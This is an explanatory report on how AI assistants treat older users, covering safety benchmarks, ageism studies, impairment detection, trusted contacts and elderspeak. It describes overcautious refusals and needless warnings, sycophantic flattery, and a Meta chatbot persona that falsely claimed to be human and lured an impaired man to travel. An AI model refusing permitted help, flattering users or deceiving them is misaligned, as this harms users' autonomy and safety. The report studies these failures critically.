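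All ten models answered the same 500 unsafe requests. A reply passed only if it acknowledged the risk and avoided enabling harm. The table's last column comes from a separate exercise in which the models only had to say whether each request was unsafe.

| Model | Passed | Failed one part | Failed both parts | Called the request unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 79.6% |
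| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87.4% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 Max | 43.8% | 41.2% | 15.0% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.2% | 41.8% | 19.0% | 42.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 57.8% | 13.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 54.0% | 17.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% | 8.4% |

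(The published figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 add up to 101%, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

Most of the failures were partial. GPT-5.1 failed both parts of the rule in 13.6% of its replies and only one part in 30.2%. Fan and colleagues don't report which part those replies failed. This matters because giving dangerous instructions with a warning is a different failure from giving safe advice without mentioning the danger. The clearest evidence that assistants let dangerous mistakes pass is the replies that failed both parts, which ranged from 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

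GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 marked the answers. Their marks matched 82% of the time, and the researchers settled the disagreements. GPT-5.1 had also helped to choose the questions and was one of the models that answered them, so it marked its own answers.

All ten models came out in 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to which assistant is safest today. A more recent test, *ElderBench* (2026), checks whether AI agents that operate a phone can follow requests as older people tend to phrase them, with more background, incomplete sentences and vague references. An agent that understood a dangerous request and carried it out could still pass.

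### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Many of the models gave failing replies to requests that they could recognise as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 95.2% of the 500 requests unsafe but gave passing replies to only 45%, so on at least half of the requests it recognised the danger and still gave a failing reply. Fan and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap". Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, giving passing replies to at least 10% of requests that it had not labelled unsafe.

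The gap is hard to interpret. The models judged only unsafe requests, so a model that called every request unsafe would have been correct every time. It can also be right to help with a request that carries some risk.

Scores rose when the researchers added a tool that checks each request, identifies the risk and gives hidden instructions to the model that answers. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 39.6% to 91.8%, GPT-5.1 from 56.2% to 91.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 89.8% to 94.6%, though gpt-oss-120b reached only 47.8%. The model is instructed to explain the risk and "why you cannot comply", which is very close to what the markers were looking for. The gains show that models follow such instructions, but they don't show whether older users would be better off.

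The researchers also trained a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, to spot unsafe requests from older users. Its accuracy rose from 63.3% to 96.2% on a set that was half safe and half unsafe. When they left the rewritten safe requests out of its training, it still caught 96.5% of the unsafe ones, but its accuracy fell to 55.2%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 86% of the safe requests, compared with about 4% for the fully trained version. A filter trained on older people mainly in examples of danger is therefore likely to flag most of their safe requests too.

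### Does the scoring reward benevolent ageism?

Benevolent ageism is well-meant treatment of older people that assumes they are less able than they are. Suppose the 81-year-old from the previous section asks how to set up a ladder to clear his gutters, and doesn't mention his experience or his daughter's help. An assistant could reply that ladders are dangerous at his age and decline to help. A marker who checks whether a reply names the risk and avoids enabling harm would pass it. The same marker might fail a reply that explained the right angle for the ladder and told him to have someone hold it, on the grounds that the instructions enabled harm. The second reply would be more useful to him and probably safer, since he may climb the ladder either way.

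How strongly the rule favours the first reply depends on which version the markers applied. The paper's main text requires a reply to acknowledge an "age-related vulnerability" explicitly, but the instructions for the AI markers require only that it name the relevant danger. Under those instructions, a reply about the ceiling light could pass by warning against working on it in the dark, which is good advice at any age. Under the main text, it would also have to mention the user's age.

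Fan and colleagues describe "protecting older adults without assuming incapacity" as a core challenge. They advise developers to treat age as one cue among several, and warn that safety filters can reduce people's autonomy by refusing harmless requests. They say their criteria require safer alternatives instead of blanket refusals, but a plain refusal meets their definition of avoiding harm.

Their written policy for safety filters is in some ways more respectful of older users than the scoring rule. It allows an assistant to help an older user train for a marathon if the user mentions no relevant health problem, and it classes "You are too old. Don't walk outside" as harmful. But if a person has dementia or seems confused, the policy classes any request that involves making a financial, medical or legal decision as unsafe, unless the person wants only information. English law requires capacity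 to be assessed separately for each decision, so the policy would block help with some decisions that the person has the right to make.

The requests may also differ from those of real older people, because a language model wrote most of them and each is a single message with no follow-up. To decide how many requests of each kind to include, the researchers asked 60 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to rate the severity of 13 broad categories of risk. They don't report the raters' ages, and they suggest using ratings from older adults in future work. The same 60 people checked a sample of the labels, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the labels. But the researchers had told them that a request could be safe for a younger person and risky for an older one, so they did not judge this premise of the test independently.

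### What a test of needless caution would need

An assistant could get a nearly perfect score on the 500 requests by refusing every older user and mentioning a danger each time, because the researchers labelled all of the requests unsafe. They also measured false alarms for their filters, but they made the safe requests by removing the danger from unsafe ones. The safe set therefore includes no capable older people with mildly risky plans, and the unsafe set may well include some.

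A better test would include users whose age and circumstances suggest different answers. The two men with gutters are an example, since the younger one is at greater risk. It should also include the same request from a 35-year-old, a 78-year-old and someone who gives no age, to show how much age alone changes the reply.

A test of how assistants treat older users would need to count refusals, unrequested warnings and oversimplified explanations as well as missed dangers. It should give credit when the assistant asks a useful question, so the conversation has to continue past the first reply. Older people should write some of the requests and judge some of the replies, because they are the people a needless warning would insult. The results should report overprotection and missed dangers separately, since a model can reduce one by increasing the other. XSTest, a general test of whether models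 refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, could serve as a starting point.

### Does advice change with the user's age?

A user's age can change what a model recommends even when it should make no difference. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of age, gender and race in people's writing affected answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. When older people asked factual questions, the models were more likely to shift their answers towards a conservative view.

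In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions and writing tasks, varying how they revealed the user's age, gender or race. Different ways of revealing the same characteristic could lead to different conclusions about whether a model was biased, so the researchers warn against relying on only one.

Stating a characteristic outright generally had a larger effect than hinting at it through a name or an earlier conversation. The three drivers all give their age, so the larger effect is the relevant one. But the study used earlier models such as GPT-4o mini, and its oldest age group started at 55, so the results may not hold for a 78-year-old using a current assistant.

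A voice can reveal age too. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested six models that process speech and found that four recommended surgery at significantly different rates for young and elderly patients. The model with the largest gap recommended it for 85.3% of the young and 73.5% of the elderly. When the models reasoned step by step, five of the six showed a difference, although the average gap shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 points. Age can be a good reason for caution about surgery, but at least two models reversed their pattern when they reasoned, so they were probably not applying a consistent medical judgement.

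Researchers disagree about whether an assistant should adapt to old age at all. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026), a test for speech models, treats personalisation as appropriate only when the user asks for it. It distinguishes children from adults but has no separate category for older people, on the grounds that any adaptation would rest on assumptions about their abilities. Ignoring the user's age could help a model do well on this test but cause it to fail GrandGuard. An assistant can avoid much of this conflict by responding to facts such as a recent fall, which are relevant at any age.

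### How models portray older people

Stories and role-play show what a model associates with old age, but not what it would tell an older user who asked for help. *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Ren and Song, 2024) found that six models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism. *AI ageism and its consequence* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a fuller paper that the same three researchers co-wrote, reached the same result and also found that ageist statements may influence people more when they come from an AI.

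*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, November 2026) looks for the same attitude in 594 stories written by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 about everyday matters such as online banking and making friends. When the researchers gave no age, the typical main character was 30, and only 6% of main characters were between 40 and 59. In stories about older adults, younger characters provided help about 55% of the time and characters of the same age only 8%. In one story, an automated refrigerator locked away an older man's food "for your protection".

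The models portrayed many older characters as capable. Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger characters, a difference that could be due to chance. The models often praised older characters' achievements as surprising for someone of their age. The study used only one prompt, in English, which asked for a story "for an older adult", and a model could have taken that phrase to describe the reader rather than the character.

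Models also misjudge older people's feelings. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5, to rate how pleasant 900 pictures would seem to adults of different ages. Sixteen gave lower ratings on average when answering as an older adult than as a young one. The mismatch with real people was clearest for 54 pleasant pictures with sensitive content. The models rated these about 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale when answering as an older adult, whereas older participants rated them about 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or over, so the human figure is uncertain.

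Other studies of generated text found similar stereotypes:

- *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model* reports that GPT-4o described older adults as warmer than younger ones but less competent and less assertive.
- Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, found that climate messages for people over 65 tended towards warmth, care and tradition, while those for young people were more assertive.
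- Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026), in *Double standards of generative AI chatbots*, interviewed five chatbots about people who use digital technology. The chatbots offered younger users tips and creative ideas, but offered older users simplification and health guidance.
- Stanford University (2025) describes research in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women younger and less experienced than men, and gave older men higher ratings, even when it started from the same information. Older women may therefore face a different stereotype from older men.

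An assistant with these associations seems more likely to be kind and overprotective towards a 78-year-old than rude to her. The studies of advice support this only weakly, because they found that answers change with the user's age but did not find that older users consistently get more cautious answers.

### Flattery and borrowed confidence

Assistants can also make the opposite mistake by being sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

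Flattery can also change how people see themselves. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political views and more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. People also preferred these chatbots to ones that challenged them, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

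An assistant can raise people's confidence without flattering them. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one experiment, they randomly chose which of 300 participants would see advice from an AI model. Those who saw it became more confident in both the AI and their own planning. In another, 200 participants chose whether to see the advice. Those who did wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss an important step that the researchers had removed from the AI's text.

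People may also take credit for the AI's work. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems to solve with ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

An older user who plans a long drive with an assistant might likewise become more confident about the trip, even though a good route doesn't improve his eyesight. This is a guess, because none of these studies was designed to test whether older people respond differently. The experiment with 200 participants matched the American population by age and included people over 75, but a sample of that size would contain only about 45 people over 65, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

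### What the developers' rules leave open

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. The December 2025 version of the Model Spec and the January 2026 version of the constitution agree on most of what matters here.

Both documents favour letting adults decide. The Model Spec tells the assistant to briefly point out when a plan may conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. The constitution asks Claude to respect people's choices, "including choices Claude would not make". If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy.

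Neither document permits flattery. According to the Model Spec, the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Under the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". An assistant following either document should not tell the mistaken driver that he knows his limits best if it has good reason to think he is wrong.

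The constitution says Claude should care about people's long-term interests without being paternalistic, and it lists needless caveats and unrequested lectures among the failures of an overcautious assistant. The Model Spec says the assistant should support users' relationships with other people, which matters for someone who might give up a visit to a friend.

The rules give less guidance on older people who may be vulnerable. The Model Spec's most detailed protections are for teenagers and people in a mental health crisis. The constitution lists the safety of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh, and it warns against guessing a user's age from weak evidence, but that warning is about children. Neither document explains how to respond to an adult who may have dementia without knowing it.

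No rule clearly covers the night drive either. The constitution's preference for autonomy applies most clearly when a person risks only their own safety, but a driver can kill a cyclist. An assistant also needs to know how much evidence of a mistake justifies raising a doubt, and whether a stated age of 78 counts as evidence at all. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best overall. This is useful, but for the three drivers, someone must still decide how much insult to capable people is acceptable to prevent one crash.

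### Testing by stage of life

In *The Watchtower Imperative* (October 2026), Williams and Scurrell propose that independent organisations should test AI models separately for six stages of life. They argue that developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind and so miss harms to everyone else. They identify five features that affect how much harm a system does, including how well users understand what an AI is, how easily they can stop using it, and how much money or authority they can commit on its advice. They consider four of the five a particular concern after 65, more than at any other stage.

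The proposed tests for older users would track whether their trust in a system stays in line with its accuracy, and how they respond to persuasive messages. Williams and Scurrell also suggest that a system should require more checks for higher-stakes decisions. This would apply at any age, so an assistant could question a $100,000 transfer without implying that the user is too old to make it.

But the proposal puts everyone over 65 in a single stage, though people that age differ enormously. It would also have regulators treat AI products for older people as high-risk by default, which could discourage companies from making such products. Williams and Scurrell accept that the stages and features are hypotheses that researchers still have to validate.

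Their plan for simulated users would avoid part of this problem by defining each user by specific traits, such as a poor understanding of AI combined with control over large sums, rather than by a demographic label. Testers could use the same method to simulate the capable driver, the mistaken driver and the driver with dementia, all aged 78, and count how often an assistant fails each one.

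## Can an assistant detect impairment, and should it tell anyone?

A tester who simulates the three drivers knows which one has dementia, but an assistant talking to a real user would have to infer it from the conversation. There is little evidence that an ordinary chatbot can do this reliably. Even if it could, the people who might act on the information, such as a daughter or a neighbour, may be the ones the user least wants to have it.

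### What a conversation can reveal

Dementia changes how people use language. *PersonaDrift* (2025), a test for software that monitors people with dementia, lists a narrower vocabulary, more pronouns, repeated topics and incoherence among the early signs. The driver with dementia might ask for the route to her sister's house three times in an hour, or forget what she was asking partway through a question. She might write "the thing you put the petrol in" because she can't find the word. She might say on Monday that she has sold her car, then ask on Friday where to have it serviced.

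All of these signs have innocent explanations. People repeat a question when the first answer confused them or when a voice assistant misheard it. Someone writing in a second language may use vaguer words, and a couple who share an account will contradict each other. Phones can also hide the signs by correcting spelling and suggesting the next word.

A change in how one person writes would be better evidence of impairment than any single message, because some people have always been vague. But *PersonaDrift* notes that collections of speech from people with dementia come mostly from isolated interviews, so researchers have little data on how a person's everyday language changes. A sudden change, over hours or days, still calls for urgent medical help.

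### How accurate is detection from speech?

Most research uses recorded speech. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and pooled the results of those that reported enough data. On average, the methods correctly identified 80% of people with mild cognitive impairment (sensitivity) and 77% of people without it (specificity). Results varied widely, with a sensitivity of 44% in one study and 96% in another. Participants usually performed set tasks, such as describing a picture or retelling a story, which make people easier to compare than everyday conversation does.

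These methods can fail when the setting changes. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on three collections of recordings and tested them on a fourth, using each of the four as the test in turn. They also compared 70 features of speech and language between people at cognitive risk and healthy people, and for 59 of them the direction of the difference varied between collections. In one collection, for example, people at risk were silent for less of the recording than healthy people, but in the other three they were silent for more. Some differences were consistent, including a higher share of pronouns among people at risk.

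The best model that used only transcripts scored 0.77 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person at risk above a randomly chosen healthy one. The model scored 0.97 on the easiest collection but only 0.52 on the hardest. Adding a few of the more reliable features raised the lowest score to 0.62, which is still poor.

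Speech-based screening can also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software in which a virtual interviewer asks 14 questions. The software wrongly classed 67 of 202 healthy multilingual people in Sheffield and Bradford as impaired (33%), compared with 29 of 219 healthy people who spoke only English (13%). Most of the multilingual volunteers were well under 65, so the rates could differ among older people. The study also can't show how many impaired multilingual people the software would miss, because none had enough English to complete the interview.

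*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes several other systems that test memory through conversation, but notes that few studies have compared such interviews directly with what clinicians do. People who use these systems know that they are taking a test, which someone asking an assistant for a petrol station would not expect.

### Does it work in typed chat?

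Researchers have studied typed chat much less. In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 153 Americans aged 55 and over about their work, families, hobbies and daily lives. Each person had first answered the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?" The researchers then tested whether AI models could infer that answer from the typed replies.

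The most accurate method correctly classified 23 of the 31 people set aside for testing (74%). With so few people, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. A program that answered "no" every time would have classified 20 of them correctly (65%). The 74% was also the best result from 18 combinations of language model and method tried on the same 31 people, so it is probably partly luck. Some of the interview questions asked directly about problems such as getting lost, which made the task easier.

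The larger problem is that the models were predicting people's own answers about their memory. The driver with dementia would probably have answered "no", because she forgets the evidence of her decline. A detector trained on such answers would learn to identify people who worry about their memory and miss those who sincerely deny a problem, the group an assistant most needs help with. The typed replies were also almost no use for predicting scores on a timed letter-comparison test, the only mental task the researchers tried to predict.

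Typing rhythm might provide further evidence. Park (2024), in *Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used a special keyboard app to compare the typing of 47 patients with that of 64 healthy people. But a chatbot that receives only finished messages has no record of how long each keystroke took.

### Most people a detector flags would be unimpaired

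Suppose that 10% of an assistant's older users are impaired, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. That sensitivity and specificity are close to the pooled results for speech, but are probably too high for typed chat.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not impaired | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 people the detector flags, 8 (31%) are impaired. The detector classifies 80% of each group correctly, but the unimpaired group is nine times as large, so false flags outnumber correct ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 33% of unimpaired people, as the British software did with multilingual speakers, only about 8 in 38 flags would be correct.

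Repeated checks would make this worse. If the detector ran once a month and its mistakes were independent, only about 7% of unimpaired users would go a year without being flagged. In practice, it would tend to misjudge the same people each time, so more users would never be flagged, but others would be wrongly flagged again and again.

A flag still raises the chance of impairment from 10% to 31%. That could justify asking one more question about the night drive, but not refusing to help or telling the user's daughter that something is wrong. Even a correct flag would not show whether the user can drive safely or has the legal capacity to decide about the trip.

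If the assistant says anything to the user, it should describe what happened and not guess at a cause. The user can check a statement like "You've asked me this three times today", but most people told "you may have dementia" would not have it. Suggesting a medical check can still help, because depression, thyroid disease and some medicines can cause treatable memory problems.

### Guessing a user's age

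Some assistants already estimate age, but they do it to identify minors. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model in ChatGPT to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. Adults whom it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. This is inconvenient for anyone, and an 80-year-old who finds the process hard to follow may be unable to complete it.

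OpenAI designed this system to separate teenagers from adults. Telling 50-year-olds from 80-year-olds is harder. In *"How Old Do You Think I Am?"* (2013), a study of Twitter users, Dong Nguyen and colleagues found that both people and software had difficulty predicting older users' ages, because most changes in how people write happen when they are young. An assistant that guessed would treat some 55-year-olds as frail and mistake some 85-year-olds for younger people, and even a correct age is weak evidence of ability.

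### What safeguards do to the people they protect

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how safeguards affect people who already have a diagnosis. Its 45 participants with cognitive impairment were aged 60 or over and had used medical question-and-answer tools, memory training, health apps or companion chatbots. Doctors or formal tests had classed the impairment as mild in 22 of them, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 participants directly. Caregivers, a roughly even mix of doctors and relatives, spoke for the other 14, who included all 11 people with severe impairment.

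The interviews revealed five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Example | Why some valued it | Why others objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI says | Listing possible causes of dizziness and suggesting a doctor | Less confident but wrong advice | Too little help with ordinary questions |
| Involving another person | Requiring a second person's face scan to change a reminder | Somebody accountable checks the decision | They could have decided alone |
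| Keeping the user thinking | Helping a man retrace his steps to find his medicine | Practice at remembering | Too many questions when tired |
| Limiting the relationship | Ending long chats and suggesting other activities | Less danger of replacing human company | The chatbot was easier to talk to than people |
| Explaining and controlling risks | Recording notices, and settings that a son manages | More privacy and oversight | Warnings that made no sense to them |

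Almost all the participants with mild impairment described conflicts between safety and independence. A 67-year-old man trusted an app more because it would not diagnose his dizziness, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A 66-year-old woman said that the extra steps, the involvement of other people and the limits on chatting had together turned tasks she could do alone into a heavy mental burden.

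Warnings did not always inform people. One woman saw a message telling her to leave a matter to her family and stopped without fully understanding why. A company might record this as a success because the risky action did not happen, but she had not made a decision.

The caregivers of people with severe impairment reported few such conflicts and mostly described the safeguards as necessary. Part of the reason is probably that the safeguards help, since a person who can't follow a list of options may need someone to choose for them. But people can also stop complaining because they have lost the ability to complain. One caregiver said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that the limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. Meng and colleagues offer several other explanations, including that people with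 severe impairment used the systems less, expected less of them and had caregivers who handled the difficult steps. A company that judges its safeguards by the number of complaints may conclude that they work best for the people least able to object.

The study interviewed nobody with severe impairment, so the evidence that safeguards helped such people comes from others who also benefited from more oversight. It relied on people's memories of using the systems and did not measure whether any safeguard prevented harm. The headings in the interview guide also resembled the five categories, so the questions may have shaped the result, although the researchers say they built the categories from the answers.

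Meng and colleagues suggest that systems should adjust their safeguards to each user, using signs such as slow replies, frustration and a record of sound decisions. This makes sense in principle, but it depends on detecting impairment reliably. A system that overestimated someone's impairment would impose the restrictions that people with mild impairment disliked most, and a user with no impairment would have even more reason to object. It would be safer to let users and their doctors choose the settings, at least until detection improves.

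### What older people keep from their families

Many older people would object if an assistant told their family that it suspected a problem, and Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) show why in *Can You Keep a Secret?* They interviewed ten pairs of Americans three times each over about three weeks. Each pair consisted of an older person on a low income who reported cognitive decline and a friend, neighbour or relative who helped them. The older people were aged 64 to 86, and only one participant had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment.

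Many of the older people hid how much help they needed, especially from their adult children. One 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair had neighbours come in to help her dress. She left her front door unlocked for them and hid this from her son, who had a full-time job and three children of college age. She wanted to stay independent of him. Helpers usually learned only what they needed to know, so a neighbour who drove someone to an appointment might hear the time and place but not the reason.

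An assistant that sent the son a summary of his mother's week would have ended this arrangement. The summary might have made her safer, since an unlocked door is a risk, but she might also have stopped telling the assistant anything.

Secrecy also did harm. Participants skipped meals, cancelled medical appointments and lived among piles of belongings that could trip them, and their helpers rarely mentioned it. One 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers his Siri alarms and digital calendar. His wife mouthed "no", and later whispered that he often missed essential things, which she quietly dealt with herself. An assistant that relied only on his calendar would have overestimated how well he was managing.

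Lee and colleagues suggest that AI could act as an "early noticer" of missed tasks. At first it might send a nearby friend one small request, and only later give distant relatives a brief summary. It could also combine errands, for instance by asking a neighbour who is already going to the pharmacy to collect a prescription. The neighbour wouldn't need to know anything about the user's memory. These proposals are based on a small study that tested no AI and did not ask participants what they would want from it. An early noticer that relied on cameras or motion sensors would need far more access to someone's home than a chatbot has.

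### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone the user names in advance to be contacted if something seems wrong. American brokerage firms have used this arrangement since 2018 under rules from their industry regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm must make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult contact from each individual customer, but a customer who declines can still open an account. The contact gains no power to trade or withdraw money. The firm may talk to them about possible financial exploitation, the customer's whereabouts or health, or whether anyone holds a power of attorney.

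A separate FINRA rule lets a firm temporarily hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must normally tell both the customer and the trusted contact within two business days, but it doesn't have to tell a contact it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. A firm can't use the rule to hold a trade just because an older customer seems to be making a mistake.

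In 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional ChatGPT feature, also called Trusted Contact. An adult user can name another adult, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and human reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The notice does not include the conversation. The feature doesn't cover the dangers in the three drivers' messages, and it wouldn't alert anyone just because a user kept getting lost or repeated a question.

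Extending it to memory problems would be harder. A brokerage sees transactions and can hold one while its staff investigate. An assistant would often have only a pattern of vague or repeated messages. On the assumptions above, about two thirds of its alerts would concern people with no impairment. A daughter who received a false alert might start doubting her mother's driving, spending and account of her own week.

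### Consent, privacy and abusive relatives

The user should at least choose the contact and know what would trigger a message. "Tell my son if I try to send money to a stranger" is narrower than permission to report anything worrying. The 86-year-old in the wheelchair might have accepted an alert to her neighbour about a missed meal but not to her son. If there is time, the assistant could show the user the message first and let her correct it. If someone's life is in immediate danger, it should urge her to call emergency services, since a contact may not see a message for hours.

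Consent becomes less certain as memory declines. A user may forget that she named a contact five years ago, or may have fallen out with him since. Reminding her from time to time would let her change her mind, but if she is unaware of her impairment, she may cancel the arrangement just when she needs it. Letting users cancel will leave some of them unprotected, but an assistant that refused would be supervising an adult against her will, based on an unreliable guess that she is impaired.

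Relatives can also be the danger. A son who takes his mother's pension may have set up her phone, learned her password and told her to name him as her contact. If she tells the assistant that money is missing and it alerts him, he learns that she has noticed. The FINRA exception for suspected abusers is a sensible model, but an assistant may have no reason to suspect him, so it should never assume that the nearest relative is safe to tell. If a user says she is afraid of someone, the assistant should help her reach a person she chooses, an adult protection service or the police. It should also avoid leaving reminders or messages where the person she fears might see them.

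Stored information creates risks even if the assistant contacts nobody. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory can save private health details from one conversation and carry them into later ones without asking the user to confirm. Its fictional example, based on real data, is a person who mentions their age, job and a cognitive symptom. An assistant needs some memory to recognise that a user has become more forgetful. But a saved note that she may have dementia could be wrong, could affect later answers on unrelated subjects, and could be visible to anyone who picks up her tablet. Saving her own words for a limited time, where she can read and delete them, would do less harm than saving a guess that she has dementia.

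### A chatbot's invitation to New York

In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. A stroke several years earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost while walking near his home. He had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. It flirted with him, repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York.

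In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set off. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, and the police told the family they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. He might have fallen on another evening, but he was making this journey because the chatbot had invited him.

A detector might not have helped, because it would have had little text to judge him by. Reuters reported that the whole exchange was only about a thousand words. A trusted contact could have told the family earlier whom he was going to meet, and they might have had time to convince him that she did not exist. But they already knew that he was leaving and still could not stop him. The chat also carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but in those messages the chatbot repeatedly claimed to be real. The study by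 Meng and colleagues shows how little a warning helps someone who can't make sense of it.

Limiting the chatbot would have been more direct. Meta could have stopped the persona from claiming to be human, inviting anyone to meet it or giving out an address. When he asked whether it was real, a plain "no, I'm a computer program and there is nobody at that address" would have removed the reason for the trip. These limits would also protect a lonely 30-year-old, and Meta could have applied them without knowing the man's age or that he'd had a stroke.

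## How can an assistant raise a doubt without talking down to the user?

Telling a man that he may no longer see well enough to drive is a comment on him, unlike telling him that a chatbot is not a real woman. He may hear the comment about his eyesight as an insult, even if it is accurate. His reaction depends partly on the wording, which researchers have studied mostly in hospitals and nursing homes.

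### Elderspeak

Elderspeak is speech to older people that resembles baby talk. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) lists its usual features, including slow speech, an exaggerated tone, short words, pet names and "we" in place of "you". Another feature is the tag question. *Words and Language Matter* gives the example "You don't want CPR? Do you?", which sounds like a choice but doesn't invite an answer.

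Most older people seem to dislike elderspeak. In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 German patients, whose average age was 82, two videos of the same scene. The nurse spoke normally in one and used elderspeak in the other. Forty patients preferred normal speech, one preferred elderspeak and four had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with "I feel treated disrespectfully" was 1.2 for normal speech and 4.0 for elderspeak.

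That video combined several features, so it can't show which ones people minded. Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *DO OLDER ADULTS APPRAISE ELDERSPEAK COMMUNICATION AS PATRONIZING OR RESPECTFUL*, asked 31 older adults to rate 41 recordings of staff caring for patients with dementia. Ten of 11 features made speech seem more patronising than neutral speech. The exception was exaggerated praise, which people minded only in an exaggerated tone. The differences were moderate. Neutral speech scored 1.7 out of 5 for being patronising, and the features scored 2.1 to 2.9.

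Elderspeak may also make people less cooperative. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, observed 88 care sessions with 16 patients. When the share of elderspeak in staff speech was 15 percentage points lower, the odds that a patient resisted care were 62% lower. But staff may also use more elderspeak with patients who are already resisting.

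García argues for keeping some adjustments for older adults. Shorter sentences and repetition can help people follow instructions, and seem patronising mainly when combined with an exaggerated tone or pet names. Healthy older adults tend to know more words than younger adults but process them more slowly, so García suggests that slower speech may suit them better than simpler words. A voice assistant could therefore speak more slowly, and a chatbot could give one instruction at a time, while both keep their usual vocabulary.

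### Reminders of age

Stereotype threat is the worry that one will confirm a negative stereotype about one's group, and this worry may lower performance. Lamont, Swift and Abrams (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Based Stereotype Threat*, pooled 37 experiments with 3,882 older people. *Correction to Lamont, Swift, and Abrams (2015)* (2018) fixed some errors and put the average effect at 0.32 standard deviations, which means a typical person under threat would score at about the 37th percentile of the comparison group.

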